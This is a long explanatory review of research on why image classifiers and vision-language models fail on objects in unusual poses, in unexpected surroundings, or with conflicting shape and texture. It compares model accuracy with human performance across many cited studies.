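Alcorn and colleagues next took renders that Inception-v3 had misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.9 and tested other models on them. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. AlexNet would have failed on nearly any selection, though, since it misclassified 99.67% of random poses in a later experiment. The wrong labels are somewhat more informative. In 27.7% of its errors, ResNet-50 gave the same label as Inception-v3, out of 1,000 possible labels.

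The comparison with YOLOv3, an object detector trained on COCO, covers the 13 objects that the detector recognised well in ordinary poses. YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of the renders that Inception-v3 had misclassified, compared with a baseline of about 19% for those Inception-v3 had labelled correctly. It identified the school bus correctly in 4 of 1,350 cases.

If classifiers fail on these poses because their training photographs lack them, adding them should help. The researchers added 1,300 misclassified renders of each of the 30 objects to ImageNet and trained an AlexNet on the enlarged dataset. They then tested it on new random poses of the same objects and on seven objects absent from the training data, which belonged to seven of the same classes.

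| Objects in the test | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| the 30 objects used in training | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| seven new objects | 99.81% | 89.2% |

So the network learned 30 particular objects and very little about buses or benches in general, which is about what one would expect from a single example per class. The training renders also shared a grey background, and Alcorn and colleagues warn that the network may have used it to tell the renders from ordinary ImageNet photographs. They suspected that training on many more objects would help but had no large, high-quality collection to test this.

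### Thirty-eight later networks

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 networks trained on between about a million and 3.6 billion images. They used 17 rendered objects, each of which a standard ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when it was near upright. They rotated each object around one axis at a time and placed it on two suitable backgrounds and a grey one.

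Every network lost accuracy on the unusual poses, by between 14.5 and 45.5 percentage points, with an average of 29.5. That is bad, but a long way from being wrong 97% of the time. Part of the difference lies in the test, since Alcorn's group varied all three angles and the distance together. When Abbas and Deny also combined all three rotations with changes in size, the losses grew to between 24.5 and 78.2 points. A simple rule predicted the results well for most networks:

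accuracy when rotated and resized ≈ accuracy when rotated × accuracy when resized

A network that correctly classifies 70% of rotated objects and 60% of resized ones should therefore get about 42% right when objects are both rotated and resized. These modest weaknesses compound in a random search over six numbers, because most of the sampled poses combine several changes.

Training on more images clearly helped, but other factors mattered too. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which had trained on 300 million images before its final training on ImageNet, had the smallest loss, 14.5 points. A much smaller network trained by the same method on the same images did no better than many networks trained on less data. SWAG trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images but did not beat Noisy Student. Abbas and Deny point out that Noisy Student's training included rotated and slanted copies of its pictures,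 while SWAG's included only cropped and mirrored ones. The CLIP models, trained on 400 million captioned images, also did worse than the size of their dataset would suggest. They were the only models with so much data that had no final training on ImageNet's labels.

Objects rotated out of the picture plane were slightly harder to classify than objects rotated within it, and all the networks did worst at 90 degrees out of plane. Even the best network mistook a tank at that angle for a shield, and a cannon for a harp or a guillotine. It also mistook a hammerhead shark for another kind of shark in views that hid the head, but a person would surely do the same.

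Only the strongest networks did better when the natural backgrounds were removed, while weaker ones benefited from upright backgrounds. The grey background may therefore have made the earlier test harder for Inception-v3 than a street scene would have.

Real objects gave a milder result. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 frames from CO3D, a collection of videos that people made by walking around everyday objects. Average accuracy was 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same classes, and four networks trained on very large datasets did nearly as well on both. People who walk around a chair seldom film it from below, however, so CO3D contains fewer extreme views than the renders do. (ObjectNet, whose photographers deliberately rotated household objects, appears below among the surveys of many models.)

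### People and models on the same pictures

Ollikka and colleagues added the missing human comparison. They rendered 51 objects without backgrounds and made 147 images: 51 upright, 51 rotated that Noisy Student EfficientNet had labelled correctly, and 45 rotated that it had mislabelled. Each question offered the correct name and a wrong one taken from EfficientNet's top predictions, so chance was 50%.

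Half of the 24 participants saw each image for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150 milliseconds, before flickering coloured squares replaced it. Everyone then repeated the task with no time limit and took about two seconds per image.

| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| people, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| people, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| people, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
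| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP (a successor to CLIP) | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
| SWAG, the best vision-only network | 100% | 70.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

People who had time to look were as accurate on rotated objects as on unrotated ones. The average accuracy of the five vision-only networks dropped from 99.6% to 67.1%, which is not far above chance. The chat models varied widely. The two Gemini models were about as accurate as people, but Claude 3 Opus scored below chance, perhaps partly because any reply other than the two names offered counted as wrong.

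The choice of images puts the networks at a disadvantage, as Ollikka and colleagues acknowledge. EfficientNet had already misclassified nearly half of the rotated images, and the five other networks averaged only 54.2% on those, against 80.0% on the images it got right. Ollikka and colleagues report that EfficientNet fails on about 14.5% of random poses. Weighting the two groups of images to match that rate would raise the networks' average from 67% to roughly 76%. This estimate is crude, but there is a gap between people and networks even on the images that EfficientNet labelled correctly, where people scored nearly 100% and SWAG 82%.

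At 40 milliseconds, people's results looked rather like the networks', but the networks tended to fail on the same images as one another, and those had little relation to the images people got wrong. All five networks called a stretcher a matchstick, while three out of four people got it right. All five also recognized the jellyfish in two pictures for which three out of four people chose "lampshade". Ollikka's group suggests that the networks relied on details, such as legs that resemble matchsticks, while people relied on overall structure. This interpretation is based on selected examples and has not been tested directly.

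The reason people need the extra time is also uncertain. For about the first 80 milliseconds, signals in the visual system travel mostly in one direction. Later areas then send signals back to earlier ones, and the coloured squares may interrupt this exchange. The vision-only networks in the study process an image in a single pass and do not benefit from longer viewing times.

Gemini's success shows that current methods can handle this kind of image, but outsiders can't tell whether the model can recognize objects in new poses or was trained on many rendered objects at odd angles.

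### Which views are unfamiliar?

A foundation model is a large model that developers reuse for many tasks, often by using the features (lists of numbers) it computes from images. In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined how the features of nine such models change as a camera moves around an object. They called a view unstable if its features differed sharply from those of neighbouring views, and set the threshold so that about 3% of views were unstable.

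They then divided the unstable views into two groups. In an accidental view, the angle hides the object's shape, as when a painting is seen edge-on. They called the remaining unstable views out of distribution. The table shows how often CLIP classified the object correctly in renderings of household goods (ABO) and in the CO3D videos. Many ABO categories overlap, so an ABO answer counts as correct if the right category is among CLIP's top five.

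| Collection | Stable views | Out of distribution | Accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABO, top five names | 68.74% | 42.56% | 3.00% |
| CO3D, top name | 78.58% | 68.45% | 48.36% |

Accidental views contain too little information for anyone to identify the object, and they probably contributed to the errors in the random search over poses. The label "out of distribution" applies only loosely to the other views, because Michalkiewicz and colleagues inferred it from the behaviour of each model's features and did not count how often a view occurred in the training data. A view that was out of distribution for one model was also usually not out of distribution for another. On a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical sets, the models averaged only 0.12 for out-of-distribution views, compared with 0.52 for accidental ones.

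Errors in image features can carry over to a chat model built on them. LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP to process images, described a mattress seen from an unusual angle as a computer. According to the researchers, this happened because a mattress looks like a closed laptop from that angle, and closed laptops are far more common in the training images.

A deliberate search can find worse poses. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) used generative models to reconstruct an object in three dimensions from a single photograph, move it and blend it back into the scene. Their program searched for poses that weakened the match between the picture and its correct description, within limits meant to keep the object recognisable. Performance fell by 65% to 80% on recognition for models such as OpenCLIP, and by nearly 50% on captioning and question answering for GPT-4o. Generative tools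 can deform an object as they turn it, so the group added a penalty for unnatural-looking results, which makes distortion less of a concern but doesn't rule it out. The poses were also worst cases, so the results don't conflict with Gemini's high score on poses that nobody had optimised to fool it.

### Learning from several views of a scene

Alcorn's group had guessed that networks would benefit from three-dimensional information. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) report evidence for this in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*. They studied VGGT, a network trained on sets of images of the same scene from different places. It was trained to predict where each camera stood and how far away each visible point was.

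The test showed three pictures, two of one object from different viewpoints and one of another object, and asked which was the odd one out. VGGT had no training on this task. The researchers gave it the pictures in pairs and read off how certain it was of its depth estimates, which should be higher when two pictures show the same surfaces. The picture with the least certain pairings was its answer. They rescaled all scores so that guessing counts as 0 and perfection as 100%:

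normalised accuracy = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

VGGT scored 83.0% and people scored 78.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. DINOv2-Large, the image network that supplies VGGT's input features, scored 28.5%. These scores are adjusted for guessing among three pictures, so VGGT's 83.0% corresponds to about 89% correct answers. The trials on which VGGT was least certain were also harder for people.

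This task requires only matching shapes. VGGT never has to classify an object as a bus, and some of the objects were invented forms with no name. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of multi-view training, because VGGT processes two pictures jointly while DINOv2 processes each one separately. Three other multi-view networks fell short of human accuracy. The study makes it plausible that multi-view training would help with naming objects in odd poses, but someone would still have to attach names to the shapes and test this.

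### Chat models released since then

No published test appears to have repeated the naming experiment with chat models released in 2026, and the models in Ollikka's comparison are now several generations old. Recent work on rotation mostly tests whether models can judge the rotation itself, rather than name the object. *RotBench* (2025) tested whether models could tell how far a whole photograph had been turned. GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually recognised an upside-down picture, with accuracies above 0.7, but had trouble identifying quarter turns. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open models detected an object's rotation 84.2% of the time. They scored only 37.1% at judging whether the rotation was more or less than 90 degrees, close to the chance level of 33.3%, while people scored 93.3%. Proprietary models did better but showed the same pattern.

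A model can fail to estimate an object's angle and still name the object correctly. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) similarly found that models could recognise a rotated image but could not predict the result of the rotation from the original.

Newer models are improving at related tasks. In *MultiView-Bench* (2026), which requires models to combine several views, accuracy on real scenes rose from 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 0.507 for Claude Sonnet 5. Viewpoint still affects accuracy. *Blueprint2CAD* (2026) asked models, including GPT-5.6, whether an engineering drawing and a rendered part matched. For every model except Gemini, accuracy on true matches was lowest when the render showed the part from above or below. Part of that drop occurred because the models were more inclined to answer "no" to those views, so not all of it reflects a failure to recognise the shape.

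## An elephant in a living room and other objects in unexpected scenes

Moving an object to an unlikely place, unlike turning it over, changes only its surroundings, so any new errors must come from the surroundings or from the editing. Rosenfeld and colleagues made such pictures with a method they call object transplanting. COCO includes an outline of every labelled object, which let them cut an object out of one photograph and paste it into another.

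In "The Elephant in the Room," researchers pasted an elephant from one COCO photograph into different places in a photograph of a living room. They ran a version of Faster R-CNN, the strongest of the five object detectors they tested, on each picture. The detector missed the elephant in five of the published pictures and labeled it a chair in another. Adding the elephant also changed the results for other objects. The detector no longer found a cup or a book in some pictures, and in one it labeled a chair as a couch.

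The researchers accept that this example may look contrived, so they also picked pairs of photographs at random, pasted a random object from one into the other and moved it in steps of 10 pixels. That gave about a thousand test images for a typical pair. In a photograph of hot dogs, adding a keyboard made the model label a partly covered hot dog as a sandwich and a doughnut. The researchers chose the published examples from a ranking by how many new classes appeared, so they are not typical.

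Rosenfeld and colleagues concede that it may be too much to expect a detector to handle objects that may never have appeared together in its training images, such as a keyboard and a hot dog. They therefore also copied objects to new places within the same photograph. Detectors still made errors, such as labelling a cow's foot near a television as a "remote" and a partly covered plant near a person's hand as a handbag or a cup. In a small trial with Google's online vision service, they placed a keyboard at two positions, both far from a sign. The service read the sign as "dog bi" in one picture and "La Cop" in the other.

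### How often the other objects changed

To measure the effect on the original objects, the researchers took 29 images and moved the pasted object across each in steps of 5 pixels. They matched the detector's boxes before and after pasting, pairing only boxes with the same label, and computed a score:

match score = total overlap of the paired boxes ÷ the larger of (boxes before) and (boxes after − 1)

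Overlap runs from 0 to 1, and the subtraction allows for the box around the pasted object. Suppose a detector finds four objects in a room. After someone pastes in an elephant, it finds the elephant and three of the four, with overlaps of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. The score is 2.7 ÷ 4, or 0.675. A position counts as affected if the score falls below a chosen threshold, so this one counts at 0.7 but not at 0.5. (The caption of the results table instead applies the threshold to each pair of boxes.)

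| Positions included | Threshold 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all positions | 20.6% | 31.3% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| pasted object covers at most 20% of any original object | 6.7% | 8.2% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
| pasted object covers no original object | 4.5% | 4.95% | 9% | 22.4% |

Much of the effect is ordinary occlusion. A detector should stop reporting a cup if an elephant hides it. The last row is more troubling because the pasted object's box touched none of the others, yet the output for them still changed at 4.5% of positions. Results at the strictest thresholds are less informative because even a slight shift in a box counts as a change.

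The score excludes the pasted object itself, so these figures, including the 20.6%, do not measure how often a detector misses an elephant, the failure that made the study famous. The study does not report that rate. It does show that these errors are easy to find by moving an object around, without any calculation designed to fool the network.

### Why a pasted object can affect the rest of the picture

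Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several causes. Detectors classify an object from the features inside a rectangle. Few objects are rectangular, so these features include some background. Pooling then summarises each part of the rectangle, often by keeping only the largest value, which may come from a neighbouring object. Each feature also has a receptive field, the area of the picture that can influence it. In a deep network this area can extend well beyond the rectangle, so distant pixels may affect the label.

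Another possible cause is the step that removes duplicate boxes. A detector first proposes many overlapping boxes, then keeps the one with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it too much. For example, it may delete a box labelled "couch" because it overlaps a higher-scoring box labelled "chair". If a pasted object hides part of the chair, the chair box's score may drop, and the couch box may survive and cause the detector to delete a third box. The pasted object can therefore affect the detection of objects it doesn't touch.

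The pasting itself may also contribute to the errors. Cutting along an outline leaves abrupt edges that rarely occur in photographs, so the picture may be out of distribution in its fine detail as well as in its combination of objects. Because pooling layers shrink the grid of features, moving an object by a few pixels can alone change the output.

One test helps to separate these explanations. YOLOv3 had labelled a partly visible cat "zebra". When the researchers blacked out everything outside the cat's box, the label stayed "zebra", so the error did not depend on the distant surroundings. When they also blacked out the pixels inside the box that didn't belong to the cat, the label became "cat", which means the misleading features came from those pixels. But when they filled the area outside the box with random values, the label changed to "dog", so pixels there can matter too.

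Rosenfeld and colleagues believe that this mixing of features causes most of the errors. The test supports this explanation for one cat. It is also weak evidence that pasted edges alone are not enough to cause the errors, because the detector labelled the cat correctly even with a sharp black border all around it. The test provides no evidence about the removal of duplicate boxes, which could still explain some of the changes far from the pasted object.

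### Separating the background from the pasting

A fairer test of context compares two composites that differ only in whether the background suits the object. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built such pairs for image classifiers from ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. In the Mixed-Same images, the new background comes from another picture of the same class. In the Mixed-Rand images it comes from a random class and so gives no information about the right label. Both sets have been through the same cutting and pasting, which should therefore cost about the same accuracy in each:

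background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Xiao and colleagues tested how much classifiers rely on backgrounds by pasting objects onto backgrounds from other images. In the first set, the background came from an image of the same class as the object, and in the second, from an image of a random class. A classifier that got 90% of the first set right and 80% of the second would have a gap of 10 points. Both sets had pasted edges, so the edges alone would not explain the gap. The study also found that classifiers could often name the class from the background alone, and that a background from the wrong class could cause errors.

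This design treats a background as either right or wrong. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, replaced the two categories with a scale. The last layer of a classifier holds a list of weights for each class, and classes that the classifier treats as similar have similar lists. The distance between two classes is then:

distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between their lists of weights

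Two lists that point in the same direction have a distance of 0, and lists at right angles have a distance of 1. Bersch's group combined the distances from ten ImageNet classifiers. They also made 1,137 empty backgrounds by removing the object from a photograph and filling the hole. They then pasted in objects from classes at increasing distances from the original object's class.

Accuracy fell steadily with distance for all 35 models tested, which included convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. It was between 9 and 19 percentage points lower for the most distant objects than for the closest. This effect is much milder than the vanishing elephant suggests. On average, an unsuitable background makes errors more frequent, but recognition does not collapse. CLIP's training on captioned web images did not remove the effect.

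Pasted edges don't explain the decline. It remained in every model after the researchers controlled for each object's size, position and particular background. It also remained in every model when they controlled for border sharpness in a separate set of 30,000 composites. Some combinations may still look wrong for other reasons, such as mismatched lighting.

The distance is hard to interpret because it comes from classifiers like the ones under test. Distances based on separately trained image networks gave the same decline, but those based on CLIP's text features, or on WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, gave differently shaped curves. The scale thus measures how unrelated two classes are for an image classifier, and nobody has checked whether people would rank the combinations in the same way. Some backgrounds, especially scenes with buildings and rooms, even helped more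 as the distance grew, while natural scenes caused most of the interference.

Given only the background, six representative models named the missing object's class 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of their wrong labels were among the 25 classes closest to the right one.

The group also examined the internal computation of vision transformers. A standard vision transformer has a list of numbers for each patch of the image, plus one extra list that gathers information from the patches and determines the label. In some errors, many patches indicated the right class but the final label was wrong. The right class was among the top five in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that sometimes swapped the first and second choices, based on where their supporting patches lay, raised accuracy by 5.7 points, but the group chose the rule using the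 same pictures it was scored on. These errors resemble the mixing of features that Rosenfeld's group suspected in detectors. However, most of the decline with distance came from pictures in which few patches indicated the object at all.

Composites make these controls possible. Surveys of animals photographed on rare backgrounds, covered below, avoid pasting altogether.

### The husky and the wolf

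Popular accounts of shortcuts often mention a classifier that used snow to distinguish wolves from huskies. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained it badly on purpose, selecting 20 training images by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

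Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people looking at a classifier's answers would notice that it relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies. They showed participants ten predictions, eight of them correct. The errors were a wolf without snow, which the classifier called a husky, and a husky in snow, which it called a wolf. More than a third of the participants trusted the classifier, and slightly fewer than half mentioned snow as a possible cue. Trust dropped after they saw explanations that marked the parts of each image that led to the prediction.

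The wolf and husky example shows that a classifier can learn to recognize snow instead of wolves if the training set allows it, and that people can miss this. It isn't evidence that classifiers trained on large collections confuse wolves with huskies. The cows on beaches and the camera traps described below with the failures in use are better evidence of the same fault in ordinary photographs.

### What people do with an object's surroundings

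People also rely on context. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite psychological work from 1972 in which people took longer to recognise objects that were out of context. Similarly, people recognised objects in odd poses nearly perfectly once they had time to look.

*Learning to See the Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Sarker and colleagues, 2022) has a related title but studies how people learn which objects belong where. The researchers replaced ordinary household items in a simulated home with invented objects called fribbles, so that nobody could already know where they belonged. Each participant watched 40 short videos of fribbles in their usual surroundings. In the test, a black box hid the fribble, and the participant had to identify it from the scene. The researchers recruited 160 people online for this task and told only some of them the fribbles' names during the videos.

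Participants did better than chance even without names or feedback, and learning the names helped only slightly. But they were far from perfect and took about 13 seconds per answer. Liu and colleagues designed a program for the task. It stores associations between objects and scenes in a separate memory, and it outperformed both groups.

The experiment shows that people learn the regularities of scenes without being taught, much as a network does when it minimises its loss. A network that uses context is therefore doing something people also do. The difference must be in how each responds to a visible object that doesn't fit its context. The experiment doesn't measure how well people recognise such an object, because the test never showed them the object.

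### Chat models that report what is usual

Chat models can also make this kind of error when answering questions about a picture. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked models whether an object was present in ordinary COCO photographs, with nothing pasted in. GPT-5 found the computer mouse in a picture of an office but missed a train in the same picture. In a picture of a baseball field, it reported a ball that wasn't there.

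The team took 50 questions from POPE, an older test of the same kind, and wrote 50 new ones about different objects in the same photographs. For a photograph with a vehicle in the background, "Is there a baseball bat?" became "Is there a vehicle?" They scored the answers by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". An F1 score is high when a model finds most of the true cases and makes few false identifications. Guessing gives a macro F1 of about 50. On the new questions, GPT-5 fell from 100 to 60.79 and Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 98.00 to 58.33.

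The full benchmark has 2,000 questions about 1,000 photographs. To find objects that were present but unexpected, the team gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects in each photograph and kept the smaller objects that it rated unlikely to be there too. For absent objects, they used CLIP to find names that fitted a very similar photograph.

| Model | POPE | ORIC benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.03 | 79.55 |
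| GPT-5 | 88.56 | 78.61 |
| InternVL3-9B | 88.68 | 76.87 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 88.13 | 74.37 |
| OWLv2 (an object detector) | 86.53 | 72.02 |

The drop is real but much smaller than in the first 50 questions. Part of it comes from size, because the unexpected objects are among the smaller half of the objects in each photograph. Size can't account for all of it, since GPT-5 also found fewer of the large objects (84.34%, against 94.30% in POPE). The selection also puts GPT-5 at a particular disadvantage, because the team chose the present objects using GPT-5's own answers about which ones were unexpected. Faulty labels are unlikely to be the main problem, since Qwen3-VL scored 78.63 on 200 of the questions after the team had people label them again.

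Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, sharpened the conflict by altering familiar things. They used image generators and short programs to add a leg to an animal, a stripe to the Adidas logo or a row to a chessboard, then asked models neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal had. The table gives the average accuracy of five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

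| Images | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| animals with an extra leg | 2.12% |
| game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.26% |
| altered car and shoe logos | 6.13% |
| flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% |
| patterned grids with one odd cell | 22.44% |
| chess starting positions with a piece missing or replaced | 26.25% |
| optical illusions, original and altered (chance is 50%) | 50.87% |
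| average of the seven | 17.05% |

People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%. The models' errors were also far from random, since 75.70% of all their answers would have been right for the usual version of the thing. GPT-5 and Grok-4, tested later, did similarly badly.

All five models scored 100% on unaltered images, which Vo and colleagues present as a check that the models know the subjects. It is a weaker check of whether they can count, because a model can answer that a puma has four legs without looking at them. Other evidence suggests that the models do receive the information they need to count. A linear classifier given only the features from the image-processing part of a vision-language model solved the leg-counting task with 95.26% accuracy. The information seems to be lost later, when the language model combines those features with what it has learned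 about pumas. Telling the models to double-check their answers or rely only on the image helped very little.

The background also affected the answers. Removing or replacing it raised mean accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and lowered the share of answers that matched the usual version from 75.70% to 35.12%. This suggests that showing a logo on a shoe makes a model more likely to give the standard number of stripes.

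*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark with a wider range of oddities, using generated pictures such as a boat in a bathroom, a black banana and a burning ice cube. Each picture has six multiple-choice questions on topics such as the objects' class, colour and number. GPT-4.1, the best model tested, scored 60.03% on these pictures and 86.08% on matching pictures of ordinary scenes. People scored 96.04% on the unusual pictures.

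A model gets credit for a picture only if it answers all six questions correctly. If the six answers were independent, GPT-4.1's 60% would correspond to about 92% per question (0.92^6 is about 0.61), and its 86% on ordinary pictures to about 97.5%, so the gap per question would be smaller. The two sets of questions also differ somewhat, since Lin and colleagues replaced the questions about oddity with questions about function in the ordinary set.

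Objects in the wrong place were among the easier cases. GPT-4.1 scored 62.30% on them but only 45.45% on objects in an impossible state or use. Another test replaced the ordinary pictures with random noise and asked only the common-sense question about each. The models still averaged about 95%, so a model can score well on a benchmark of ordinary scenes without using the pictures.

A familiar appearance can also mislead a classifier. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports that CLIP was at most 81% accurate at telling real objects from toys, statues, drawings and other look-alikes when it was given only written descriptions to choose between.

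The newest models in these tests, such as GPT-5, Grok-4 and Qwen3-VL, date from 2025, and Lin's group tested nothing newer than GPT-4.1. The results show that training on web-scale data did not by itself eliminate the reliance on expectation. It is unclear how much the models of late 2026 still share it.

### Changing what the model learns from

One remedy for a background shortcut is to break the connection between background and label in the training images. Roder and Schweighofer automate this in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026). They mark the foreground in a few hundred training images and train a small network to find it in the rest. Another network fills the holes that the objects leave in the backgrounds. They then paste each object onto many different backgrounds and train the classifier on the resulting images.

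The method was tested on Waterbirds, a set of composite images in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird type and background the classifier handles worst. In the harder version of the test, every waterbird in the training set appears over water and every landbird over land, so the background predicts the label perfectly.

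| Method, trained without exceptions | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| ordinary training | 33.4% |
| an earlier method using exact outlines of every bird | 79.1% |
| automated background swapping | 92.2% |

Several other remedies did worse than ordinary training here because they work by giving more weight to exceptions, and the training data had none. Swapping backgrounds succeeds because it creates them. Even crudely filled-in backgrounds lowered accuracy by only a few points. However, Waterbirds images were already made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so the dataset favours a method that does the same.

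Roder and Schweighofer also tested large models without further training. On Waterbirds, CLIP's worst-group accuracy was 31.5%, while Qwen3-VL reached 70.6% when told to ignore the background and did much worse without that instruction. CLIP chose correctly between the two labels for only 60.0% of all the pictures, so it may have had trouble with the unusual categories as well as the backgrounds. On generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, CLIP did very well, and its worst-group accuracy of 79.9% in the hardest version beat every specially trained classifier. The researchers attribute this to the large number of dog pictures on the web, so the benefit of web-scale data seems to depend on the subject.

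Targeted training can help a chat model too. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL on 600 questions like those in their benchmark, rewarding correct answers, and its score rose from 79.55 to 82.79. Most of the gain came from the model less often reporting objects that weren't in the image. It became only slightly better at finding unexpected objects that were present.

Robots that learn from demonstrations have the same weakness, with worse consequences than a wrong label. A robotic foundation model is a large model that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Developers usually fine-tune it (train it further) on demonstrations of a particular task. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues argue in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) that this training encourages shortcuts because it corrects the robot's movements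 without specifying which parts of the image should guide them.

Their remedy is a small network that produces a mask, a map of how relevant each part of the image is to the task. They trained it on frames that people had marked, then added a term to the loss:

total loss = error in the movements + λ × mismatch between the model's attention and the mask

Attention here is the weight the model gives each part of the image, and λ sets how much the mismatch counts. The robot needs the mask only during training. The table shows how often a real robot arm succeeded when the researchers added irrelevant objects or changed an irrelevant part of the scene, with 30 attempts per entry.

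| Task, with distractions | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| assembling a drawer | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| assembling a lamp | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| assembling a table | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| folding cloth | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| storing a garment in a closet | 0.23 | 0.53 |

With only 30 attempts each, the gain for cloth folding could easily be chance, but success rose in all five tasks, and simulations with four different models gave similar improvements. Distractions still lowered success even with the mask, from 0.83 in the undisturbed scene to 0.67 in the disturbed one for drawer assembly. Sun and colleagues also report that the model's attention matched human markings much better after training with the mask. This is weaker evidence than the success rates because the training rewarded that match.

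### When the surroundings help

A model that ignored context would lose useful information. Bersch's group found that accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 points when they placed objects on plain or noisy backgrounds instead of leaving them in their own scenes. Cutting and pasting the objects may have caused some of that drop, but the background-only results leave little doubt that natural scenes help.

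Probability theory gives a standard for how much they should help. If the evidence from the object's own pixels is separate from the evidence of the scene, then:

odds that the object is an elephant = odds given the room × strength of the evidence from the object's pixels

Suppose the odds of finding an elephant in a living room are 1 to 100,000, and a dim grey shape is 100 times as likely to appear if an elephant is there as if it isn't. Seeing the shape raises the odds to only 1 to 1,000, so "no elephant" is still the sensible answer. A clear view of the trunk and ears might be 10 million times as likely if an elephant is there, which would raise the odds to 100 to 1 in favour of an elephant. A good observer therefore relies less on the room when the object is clearly visible.

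By this standard, a detector that misses a plainly visible elephant gives the room too much weight or loses the evidence from the animal, but a chat model that overlooks a tiny, unexpected object may have made a reasonable guess. Li and colleagues similarly describe the errors in their study as cases where the local evidence is weak and the scene suggests a different answer. Their benchmark consists of questions on which the scene is misleading, so any observer that uses context will tend to do worse on it than on ordinary questions, even if context helps that observer overall.

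Models differ in whether an object's natural surroundings help them identify it, so the effect has to be measured for each one. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, showed two models an object either in its original scene or alone on grey, and asked them to choose its name from eight. Without the scene, InternVL3.5-14B's accuracy fell from 91% to 76%, while LLaVA-1.5-13B's rose from 62% to 71%. InternVL's gain from the scene may be partly a product of the test, because each of the seven wrong names was typical of a different kind of scene. A model that recognised a kitchen could rule out most of them without identifying the object.

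## Experiments that separate shape from texture

An object's surface can mislead a classifier just as its surroundings can. In ordinary photographs an elephant has both an elephant's outline and wrinkled grey skin, so a network can label it correctly using either. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) found that networks trained on photographs became sensitive to small differences in shape and could predict people's judgements of shape. This fitted a common view that networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole objects. Two studies published in late 2018 challenged that view by testing networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

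### A cat's outline with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer to redraw pictures with the surface patterns of other pictures. In their best-known example, they redrew a cat with the texture of elephant skin. A ResNet-50 labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with 0.711 confidence and a close-up of the skin "Indian elephant" with 0.814 confidence. It labelled the combined picture "Indian elephant" with 0.639 confidence, and its next two choices were a lemur and a black swan.

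The researchers made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 16 categories, such as cat, car and bottle, with five for every pairing of shape and texture. They excluded 80 from the analysis because the shape and texture came from the same category. They used only objects and textures that the four networks in the study had classified correctly when shown separately. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

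Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network gives the shape's category for 180 of the 1,200 pictures, the texture's category for 540 and some other category for 480. Its shape bias is 180 ÷ 720, or 25%. A network with 18 shape answers and 54 texture answers would also have a shape bias of 25%, although it gave the shape's or texture's category for only 72 pictures. Shape bias therefore measures which cue a network favours but doesn't measure how well it recognises either. This matters because, as Geirhos's group notes, many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks.

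| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| people | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

When the researchers asked another ten people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, those people still showed a substantial shape bias.

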